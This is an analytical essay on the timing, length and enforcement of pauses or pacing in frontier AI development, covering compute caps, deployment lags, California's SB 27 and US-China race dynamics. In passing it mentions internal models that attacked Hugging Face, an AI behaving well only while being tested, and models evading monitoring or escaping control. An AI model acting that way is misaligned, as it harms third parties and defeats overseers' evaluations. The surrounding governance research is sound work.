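Bostrom also considers a version in which AGI would normally take another five years and safety research advances by 5 percent a year in the meantime. If developers could choose their speed and the initial risk were 50 percent, they would do best to reach AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Nobody can skip five years of research, but the calculation explains his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to move quickly towards AGI and then slow down before using it widely. The advice depends on his assumption that safety research advances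 mainly as AI becomes more capable. If researchers could learn just as much from today's models, they would have no reason to hurry towards more dangerous ones.

Gan finds that an early pause usually works better. In Gan's main scenario, a month of waiting helps most at the start of the 18 months of development. The benefit then declines, and from about month 16 another month of waiting increases total risk, because the state risk of the current model is greater than the risk researchers can still prevent.

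Even if working on stronger models makes research three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, a 12-month pause still does the most good at the very start. The best starting date moves to about month nine only if half of what researchers learn at the start would also be useless for the strongest models. In that case, a pause starting in month nine lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 27 percent, while an immediate pause lowers it to 30 percent. So even under assumptions that favour waiting, pausing too early leaves the risk only about three percentage points higher.

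A late pause also cannot undo risks that people have already taken, which matters if a regulator has promised to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling. Gan tests a ceiling of 0.15 a month for all companies together, again assuming that research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades. A 12-month pause keeps the hazard below this ceiling only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8, a window of about ten weeks. If it begins sooner, researchers don't learn enough to protect people from the final models, and if it begins later, companies have already exceeded the limit. No starting date works with the ceiling of 0.049 that Gan uses in the main scenario.

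Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about how dangerous a powerful system is before it is launched. In most of Bostrom's models, AI kills nobody before the launch, so the only harm from taking time to study a finished AGI is the ordinary deaths that happen in the meantime. Gan counts state risk even when a company runs a model only for research. The incidents of 2026 support Gan, since OpenAI's internal models attacked Hugging Face without any deliberate launch. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous once AGI exists. If the death rate doubles at that point, the best pause for a starting risk of 20 percent shrinks from 1.3 years to about seven months.

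They also mean different things by "early". Gan's 18 months begin when AI can do all of software engineering without people. OpenAI's agents could not yet do this in October 2026, so even Gan's earliest pause is still in the future. It would come much later than the pause people debated in 2023, and researchers would already have very capable models to study. Someone could accept Alexander's reason for not pausing in 2023 and still agree with Gan about pausing well before the most dangerous models exist.

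### Recognising the right moment

Alexander himself points out that developers may not know when they are on the verge of dangerous AI. Slow, steady progress would give them time to notice, but recursive self-improvement might not. In Gan's scenario, half of the capability gain comes in the last three months. A government that planned to act at the halfway point would have only weeks to recognise that point and make companies comply.

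This uncertainty favours pausing somewhat too early over pausing too late. In Gan's calculations, pausing early usually loses only a little of the possible benefit, while pausing very late can make things worse. If safety research produced nothing, a 12-month pause starting after about month 13 would increase the risk. Alexander notes that supporters of a surgical pause also recommend being very cautious about the timing.

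Bostrom points to a risk that such models omit. If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would matter more. A government that can pause only once therefore has a stronger reason to wait than one that can pause repeatedly.

Developers could also base the timing and length of a delay on test results instead of fixing them in advance. Bostrom models a company that has just built AGI and knows only that its risk is somewhere between 1 and 99 percent. Each time researchers reduce the risk by a fifth, they run an imperfect test and decide whether to launch or keep working. In one version, the company waits an average of 1.4 years if the initial risk was 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent.

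Testing can lengthen or shorten the average delay. In one version of Bostrom's model, it raises the average from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If research stays more productive for longer, testing instead cuts the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The risk is then slightly higher, but people still gain overall because they get the benefits sooner. These results assume that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. The tests would be useless if an AI recognised them and behaved well only while being tested. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

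Carlsmith would also avoid relying on one well-timed pause. He imagines rules that would make developers stop at each new level of capability until they show that they meet the safety standard for the next step. Regulators would keep weighing the benefits of further delay against its drawbacks, and could adjust the standard if projects outside the rules were catching up. They would still have to recognise, before each step, whether it was too dangerous, but they would not have to identify the last safe moment years in advance.

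## How much time would the proposed measures buy?

Carlsmith's rules, which would stop developers at each new level of capability, help only if stopping holds capability back. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists the inputs to AI development as computing power for training, computing power for experiments, and the labour of people and AI systems. When a rule takes away one of these, researchers carry on with the others.

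While Anthropic's training run is postponed, for example, researchers keep testing algorithms on smaller models, so the run starts about six weeks late but with a better method. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 5 percent faster than the old one, 42 days without it would set research back by about two days. In a much more detailed simulation by AI Futures Project, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

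Stopping large training runs would buy more time if researchers needed them to improve algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers limited to small runs might dismiss the technique. Davidson guesses that this effect is too small to slow recursive self-improvement much, and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

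Slowing the growth of all computing power has a much larger effect than postponing a single training run. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete.

### Estimates for four measures

AI Futures Project produced all the estimates in the table below. Models like theirs usually combine the size of a training run and the efficiency of the software into one quantity, effective compute. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half the chips, effective compute doubles. Researchers find such algorithms by running experiments, and better AI speeds up their work. To estimate a delay, forecasters restrict one of these inputs in the model and compare when AI reaches a given milestone with and without the restriction.

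| Measure | What it restricts | What auditors have to check | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large training run starts 6 weeks late | The date of that run | That the company is not training the model elsewhere | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | New models' help with capability research | Which models do research inside the company, and whether results come in from outside | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
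| 60- to 90-day waiting period | The same | The same | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Experiments, training and AI researchers | How much computing power the company has and what it does with it | About a year to the rapid phase of self-improvement |

A waiting period delays the later milestone more because every new generation of models has to wait. The figures for a wait of 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The figures for a 14-day wait assume that a company keeps the rule throughout the rapid phase, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

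A waiting period can also help safety research that depends on AI capability. If safety researchers are allowed to use a new model immediately, they get a better assistant before their colleagues in capability research do. A law would have to permit this explicitly and stop companies from passing off capability research as safety work.

The cap buys the most time because it restricts several inputs at once. A rough calculation suggests the delay might be about a year. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capability research. A 15 percent cap would cut that to less than a quarter of its former amount. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, capability research would have as much computing power as before after about 12 and a half months. A cap on the absolute amount of computing power would not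 loosen as the company bought more chips.

The cap doesn't guarantee that the freed chips go to safety. In the same illustration, when the company cuts capability research to 19 percent, customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent, while the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises only from 4 to 11 percent. Lawmakers benefit from the extra calendar time either way, but safety research would benefit more if the rule also set a minimum for it.

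The waiting-period figures are medians of wide distributions, and Larsen and Dean call the one-year figure a rough estimate. Nobody has tried these measures during rapid self-improvement, so the forecasts can't be checked against experience. AI Futures Project also wants a slowdown and recommends the measure that performs best in the forecasts. The ranking of the measures is more credible than the numbers because it follows from how many inputs each one restricts.

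Two members of the project, elifland and romeo (2026), compare caps with waiting periods in the LessWrong forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They consider caps about as good or slightly better, though they might change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period has more effect once AI does most of the research. They would combine the two if politics allowed it.

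### Verified disclosure of computing power

A company could comply with a cap in its known data centres and break it in one auditors have never seen. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore argues that almost every measure short of switching off the chips depends on knowing how much computing power a company has and how it uses it.

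Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a longer web version of the proposal, describe how this could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who started it, which model and data it used, and how long it ran.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and people and AI systems sort the jobs by purpose. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety.
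3. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the shares and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something other than capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Sorting jobs is hard because the boundary between safety and capability research is unclear, as Belrose observed. The company could also do research on rented chips that its logs don't cover. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic procedure is too weak for a company with a strong incentive to cheat. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reports using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent, which would shorten the delay considerably.

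Checking that a company is observing a waiting period requires the same records and more. Auditors must confirm that no new model is doing capability research anywhere in the company. They also have to consider research done through the version sold to customers or with another company's model. A rule about safeguards needs similar checks, because a company could switch the safeguards off on hidden chips.

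Anthropic has already published figures on its use of computing power and plans to let outside evaluators verify them. Disclosure alone adds no time, but it lets a company that slows down prove to competitors that it has done so. A government can also write a rule faster once companies and auditors have tested the procedure for disclosing and verifying the figures.

### Input limits or safety cases?

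Caps and waiting periods restrict the inputs to AI research regardless of how dangerous the next model is. The main alternative is to let a company continue only if it makes a convincing safety case.

The best argument for safety cases is that they target the danger itself. A cap slows a careful company as much as a careless one, and it stays in place even after researchers have solved the problem it was meant to give them time to solve. Under a limit on risk, companies have a reason to work on safety because doing so lets them continue sooner. AI Futures Project gives the example of algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Companies under a risk limit would have a reason to adopt them together, whereas under a cap each would want to get the most out of its remaining chips. Safe progress also gives researchers more time with capable models. For these reasons, the group considers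 a well-run limit on risk the ideal system.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) nevertheless argues for input limits first, on the grounds that nobody currently knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make disputed judgments about complicated documents, under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, which would leave companies as reckless as before but with official approval.

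Westover also asks what would happen if regulators had a magic box that could show without error whether releasing a model would directly cause harm. Thieves could still steal the methods behind a blocked model, or a company might get so close to a dangerous model that it had no time to stop. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Governments would also have less time to negotiate, and rivals would have little reason to believe a promise to stop later.

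Some of these objections apply only to rules about releasing models. A regulator could demand a safety case before training begins, and could require it to cover the company's security against theft. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. Rules like these answer much of the magic-box argument, but auditors would still have to assess the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, which is harder than testing a finished one.

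The dispute depends mainly on whether outsiders can judge risk well enough today. If they can't, a crude limit on inputs is better, because auditors can count chips more reliably than they can detect hidden intentions. But the limit has to end eventually, and someone then has to judge whether researchers used the time well. Westover accepts this and wants to develop a science of risk assessment while input limits are in force. Amodei's proposal also combines both approaches, since its waiting period is an input limit.

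### Training compute is a poor measure of capability

Both approaches need a way to tell which models are advanced enough to matter. Lawmakers have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training. California's SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10^26 FLOPs to train most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would miss some strong models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).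 Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, which McCandlish thinks would affect Anthropic more than most other companies.

Even the lower threshold will become outdated. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, in less than two years a company could use 10^25 operations to train a model that matches one that takes 10^26 today.

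backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that if frontier models need so little computing power, a small group of chips that nobody monitors could soon be enough to build a dangerous one. Another LessWrong user replied that Anthropic had described most of its models, not all, and that the strongest may have needed more. The disclosure is weaker evidence against a cap on all capability research, because experiments and AI researchers also need computing power, not just the final training run.

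OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a better model. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Kaplan welcomes the proposal but points out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss might also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous.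 Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Companies could also manipulate the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, so it would comply with the limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first step, though they think companies may be able to automate AI research with existing pretrained models by improving only the later stages of training.

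### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would turn both a compute cap and a waiting period into law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain how they would work from 1 April 2027:

- **The cap** would limit the share of computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier research and development. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on this work in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.
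- **The waiting period** would begin whenever a developer last changed a model above that size. The developer could continue to train and test the model, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security. But it could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to substantially improve its architectures or training methods.

The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the waiting period, so nobody can calculate the delay precisely. Lifland and colleagues think the delay might be about a year, an estimate they call quite optimistic. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors.

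Lifland and colleagues' main concern is that models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt. A new, efficient model below this threshold may already be better than the older, larger models that developers could use after a waiting period of several months. A developer could then use the new model for research without waiting, and perhaps also avoid the cap. Developers might also let a startup do the research for them. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

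Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes monthly reports on computing power that independent auditors would verify. But Lifland and colleagues point out that this verification would become mandatory only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then, each developer could choose a way of counting operations that lets it report a smaller share for research. From July 2027, the governor's emergency services office could set a minimum for computing used on safety or limit the pace of AI progress in other ways.

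April would be very early for a law like this, given how long even SB 53 took, but it could still be too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, thinks there is an even chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and his colleagues' median forecasts are later that year. Congress could also block the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan federal draft, not yet introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

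## What if rivals keep going, or progress jumps when the pause ends?

California can restrain developers that do business there, and Congress can restrain American ones, but neither can restrain a developer in Beijing. If Chinese companies keep improving their models while American ones wait, a less careful developer could be in the lead when the delay ends. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, because AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but any company or country that slows down alone risks losing.

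How far a rival catches up during a pause depends partly on how long the pause lasts and on the rival's capability and effort. A rival with its own chips and researchers gains ground every month, and faster if it works harder, but one that mainly copies the leader's models has less to copy once the leader stops.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks AI may be different, because an AI that escapes control would destroy the winner along with the loser.

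In his example, a government believes humanity has a 50 percent chance of extinction if that government builds superintelligence first and a 60 percent chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, safety research lowers the risk to 10 percent, and the resulting world order is between what the two sides want.

The government's best choice depends on how much it values a world led by its rival. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to a world it leads, 0.5 to a world its rival leads and 0 to extinction, and that each side is equally likely to win if both rush. The table shows the government's expected values under these assumptions. For example, 0.675 is a 90 percent chance of survival multiplied by 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5.

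| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government goes slowly | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Government rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The government should match its rival, whether the rival rushes or goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. With these numbers, going slowly is the better choice if the government thinks there is more than about a 46 percent chance that its rival will do the same. Carlsmith warns that expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, because a government that announces that its rival will obviously rush gives the rival a reason to rush.

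The prisoner's dilemma returns if the government values a world led by its rival at less than about 0.11, which is barely better than extinction. Someone who expects a Chinese-led order to bring permanent tyranny might choose a value that low. Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this fear.

The case for restraint is stronger if the two projects' risks are independent. When both sides rush, either project could destroy the world, and humanity would have only a 20 percent chance of surviving both. The value of joining the race then falls from 0.35 to 0.15, so the government would do better to go slowly even if its rival rushed.

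The terms of a slowdown matter too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Suppose China sees the race as the government in the example does, and a deal would guarantee an American-led order. Mutual restraint would then be worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, to China, less than the 0.50 it could expect from rushing while the United States waited. A deal that locks in the current ranking can therefore turn a stag hunt back into a race. Salib concludes that the United States will have to back its offer with a threat.

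### What false beliefs do to the game

Suppose the rival government thinks the risk of extinction is 2 percent, no matter how fast anyone develops AI. It values rushing while the other side waits at 0.98 and mutual restraint at about 0.74, so it rushes. It has no reason to sign an agreement either, because it also values both sides rushing at about 0.74, and it would get the benefits of AI sooner.

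The cautious government expects its rival to rush. It then expects 0.35 from rushing and 0.20 from waiting, so it rushes as well. One side's mistaken belief is enough to make both race. Carlsmith points out that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would at least welcome an enforceable agreement.

Better evidence might solve this problem, but inspectors cannot. Some of that evidence appears only as AI becomes more capable, as it did with the incidents of 2026, but scientists and diplomats can also share what people already know. A second common mistake is harder to correct. If each side believes its own engineers are more careful, at least one side is wrong, and both have an extra reason to rush.

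### How much caution can a leader afford?

*AI race* summarises the main findings of a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity between the teams, which also runs from 0 to 1.

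With two teams that know each other's capabilities, a short calculation shows how safe the leader can be:

1. The leader is ahead by an amount d and chooses safety s.
2. The other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d.
3. If it overtakes, it can expect almost s − d. If it accepts defeat, it can expect s × (1 − enmity).
4. It therefore accepts defeat as long as s is no more than d / enmity.

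A leader who is 0.2 ahead of a rival, with enmity at 1, can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, and if it falls to 0.2 or below, complete safety. Halving the enmity raises the safety level as much as doubling the lead.

Teams also take fewer precautions when capability has little effect on who wins, since any team can then get ahead by being reckless. *AI race* notes that technology largely determines how much capability matters, but people can reduce enmity by building trust or sharing technology. The model leaves out the main benefit of a delay, because the teams choose their precautions once and learn nothing while they wait.

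### How long would the American lead last?

A developer that is six months ahead can stop for six months or work at half speed for twelve before its rival catches up, assuming the rival's speed does not depend on the developer's. Either way, the developer delays its own progress by six months.

Most estimates put the American lead over China at four to nine months. AI Futures Project put it at about four to eight months in August 2026. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November, puts it at six to nine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Some American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so comparisons of released models may understate the lead.

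The assumption about the rival's speed is probably wrong, though. Chinese developers get much of their progress by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones, and by using algorithms that Americans discovered. If the Americans stopped, they would no longer supply new models to distill or new algorithms to use. AI Futures Project therefore thinks China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, which is longer than its current lag.

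Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could extend their lead over China to 12–24 months by preventing distillation and closing loopholes in export controls on chips. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hurt, but its claim fits the evidence that those companies rely heavily on copying.

Theft could eliminate the American lead. A finished model is a set of numbers called weights, and a spy who copies the weights has the model. American companies cannot yet protect theirs against a hostile state, so if they sprint to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If companies slowed down and used the time to improve their security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. But if they paused without improving security, a thief could take the best American model and continue developing it.

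### Forethought's case that the United States can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' research lead over China matters less than its much larger lead in computing power. Parrack, who works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Freedom Frequency puts the ratio at about seven.

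A single company has a smaller advantage. According to Parrack, a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan assumes the same square-root relationship for safety research. The American company could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

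The same rule gives a rough test of the 15 percent cap on capability research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the cap leaves a company with less than a quarter of its former computing power for such work. If its Chinese counterpart keeps using the uncapped share, the American company would have about 0.8 times as much computing power for research as its rival and would progress about 9 percent more slowly, losing roughly one month of its lead each year. In a full pause, it would lose its lead within months. Parrack's argument therefore supports pacing much better than pausing.

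Parrack gives two more reasons to think the delay from pacing is tolerable. First, recklessness also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Second, even if Chinese models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of its own, in factories, laboratories or the military. If China used half its computing power for research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power as China left for everything else. If three American companies each matched it, the United States would have about 15 times as much left.

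Running more copies of an AI matters less if the other side has a better model. A thousand ordinary programmers may not find a security flaw that one exceptional programmer sees, so a large American workforce of slightly weaker AIs might not make up for losing the lead.

Parrack also considers three ways in which the argument could fail:

- **China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate.** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* considers it likely that China will build huge clusters so that at least one of its developers comes close to American ones. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written when the group put the American advantage at five to one, estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, barely 1 percent. But China as a whole had 15 percent, and the scenario has it devote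 10 percent to one project. That would erase OpenAI's advantage.
- **Export controls might fail.** CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the US decision to sell China more powerful chips could advance its domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a government still choosing between bargaining over its controls and enforcing them strictly. A government that sold the chips while slowing its own companies would give away the advantage that makes slowing down affordable.
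- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** AI Futures Project replies that it could speed up again if China were about to become dominant. To do that in time, it would have to know how advanced China's secret projects were, and a new training run would still take months.

Pooling is the most serious of these objections because China can do it without American help. It is also the one the United States could match, by letting its companies combine their chips, though that would concentrate control over AI.

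Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that having ten times as much computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. A lead that long would leave more room for caution than one of a few months, but only while the computing advantage lasts.

### Better algorithms let smaller rivals catch up

A country or criminal group with few chips can also catch up by finding more efficient algorithms. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader has paused, an actor with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to catch up. That takes about 3.3 halvings, or 2.2 years.

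The eight-month estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates a 3.5-fold gain each year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho and others, suggests about sixfold. The table shows how long the leader could pause before others reached the same level.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Rival with 10% of the computing power | Rival with 1% |
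|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 3.5-fold gain per year | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Sixfold gain per year | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

These rates describe a world where thousands of people at well-equipped companies look for better algorithms and often learn from one another. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause removes many of those people and the chips they use for experiments. An illicit project would have to do much of the research itself. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a project with a tenth of the leader's chips would work about a third as fast. It would need 7 years instead of 2.2, or 4 instead of 1.3.

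Automated research, however, could speed up a hidden project. With capable AI models, the project could run thousands of automated researchers around the clock without recruiting anyone, so it might progress faster than the historical rates suggest. It could also benefit if the rules of the pause let lawful developers keep improving algorithms and publishing the results, since illicit developers could use them too.

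Safety checks between hostile states create a similar problem. Suppose an international body must see how the next American model works before approving it. If some inspectors report to Beijing, China learns the secret methods and can use them in any hidden project. Carlsmith thinks this could be a major obstacle, because the leading country would have to share its most valuable secrets to get permission to continue. Within one country, companies can show such secrets to a regulator that does not compete with them.

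Even so, he thinks a large group of countries could prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power. Regulators could tighten the limits as algorithms improved. He doubts that such controls would work for decades.

### Would progress jump after a pause?

Even if every rival stops, an overhang of chips or algorithms could cause progress to jump when the pause ends. The size of the jump depends on which inputs keep growing during the pause.

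Suppose the number of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, and algorithms become six times as efficient each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows 24-fold in a normal year. If a 12-month pause stops algorithm research but not chip purchases, a developer resumes with four times as much effective compute as before the pause. That increase would normally take a little over five months. The developer can quickly make up about five of the 12 months, so the pause delays AI by about seven months.

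If researchers also kept improving algorithms, the whole 24-fold increase would be available when the pause ended. The pause would then delay the next model by little more than the time needed to train it. If neither chips nor algorithms improved, there would be no overhang.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* similarly argues that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back only one input while everything else continued at full speed. But a chip shortage had just held developers back, so it seemed unlikely that a pause would remove every obstacle at once. A developer that resumes also has to take chips away from customers, prepare data and train the new model, which spreads the jump over months.

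Companies would have good reasons to keep buying chips during a pause if they could still sell access to existing models and expected to resume training soon. Investors who expected a pause to last ten years would be less willing to pay for new data centres, though those already under construction would probably open anyway. Belrose argued in 2023 that chips would keep improving even during a long pause, because people also use them for games and scientific computing. At the historical rate, a given sum would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years.

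The nuclear test moratorium shows that an overhang can happen. American and Soviet designers kept developing weapons they could not test, and after the moratorium the Soviets set off a burst of explosions that included the most powerful bomb ever tested. A ban on large training runs would likewise still allow smaller experiments.

A jump in progress after a pause is dangerous mainly if fast steps are riskier than slow ones. Suppose a developer makes five months' progress in one month, and the monthly hazard rises with the square of the speed, as in one variant that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider. The hazard would be 25 times as high for a fifth of the time, so the same progress would be five times as risky as at normal speed. People would also have had no time to get used to the intermediate models.

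Regulators could reduce the danger by lifting the restrictions gradually. If they released the extra chips over a year, the developer would make about 17 months' progress in those 12 months, instead of gaining the first five months' worth almost at once. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this, since competing interests would fight over every step.

A gradual restart also requires someone to remain in control of it. If an international agreement collapses, each country has a reason to use all its idle chips before the others do. AI Futures Project calls such chips "dry tinder" and thinks they matter more for international agreements, which could last years or decades, than for an American pause of about a year. A company can also switch chips from serving customers to AI development, so regulators would have to watch those chips as closely as idle ones.

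### Could a pause become permanent?

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett had the opposite worry, that a pause might never end. He put the chance of an indefinite ban at 10 to 50 percent, defining such a ban as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

Barnett described three ways this could happen. A government could pass an open-ended ban, as many have done for human cloning. It could also extend a temporary one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power stations for three months, and later that year it decided to phase out nuclear power altogether. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that nobody can meet them. Barnett partly blamed such rules for the near absence of growth in American nuclear power since 1990, although building new plants remained legal.

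He thought AI was especially likely to get stuck in this way, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. If companies have to prove that their models are safe before they resume, they might wait for decades. An overhang would make this worse, because governments that fear a jump may keep postponing the restart, and each delay makes the potential jump larger.

The pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research ended, and human cloning never had an industry as large as AI behind it. In 2026 the EU relaxed its timetable for AI rules and Congress failed to pass any, so governments don't seem eager to ban AI permanently. But Germany phased out nuclear power even though that industry was large too, and most Americans in recent polls want AI to slow down or stop. A major disaster could quickly make a permanent ban popular.

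A law could set a date for the restrictions to expire unless legislators renew them. This would keep the restrictions from staying in force just because legislators neglected to repeal them, but voters could still press to keep them. The restrictions could also expire before researchers have made enough progress, so the date has to allow for slow research.

Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts humanity could stick to that decision, because its restraint will be too imperfect. The fear that a ban will become permanent and the fear that some developers will evade it therefore partly offset each other. If small groups can catch up within a few years, a ban will not last for decades unless someone enforces it with extraordinary power.

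### Who would enforce a long pause?

The longer a pause lasts, the smaller the projects its enforcers have to find. Suppose algorithms keep improving at past rates, and training a certain model takes 10^26 operations today. In five years, training an equally capable model would take about 5.5 × 10^23 operations if the requirement halves every eight months, or about 1.3 × 10^22 if it falls sixfold a year. With chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the first training run would take about 500 chips a month, and the second about a dozen. Inspectors can find a huge data centre by its power supply, but they would have to search ordinary offices to find a dozen chips.

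Enforcers could try to stop research on algorithms instead, but some of it takes little more than a computer and an idea. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such projects worldwide would be "extremely scary in itself", and much worse than monitoring chips. Barnett feared that a long pause would require something like a global police state. He argued that the effects of such a state could outlast the pause, just as decades of communist rule still influence voting in eastern Germany.

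A national regulator could restrain AI companies without building AI itself. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but does not build them, and an AI regulator could likewise approve models while several companies kept competing. Rival states have no comparable regulator that they all trust, so they might merge their projects into one, or one state might use military superiority to restrain the others. In either case, the people who decide when AI may advance would also control the most powerful AI.

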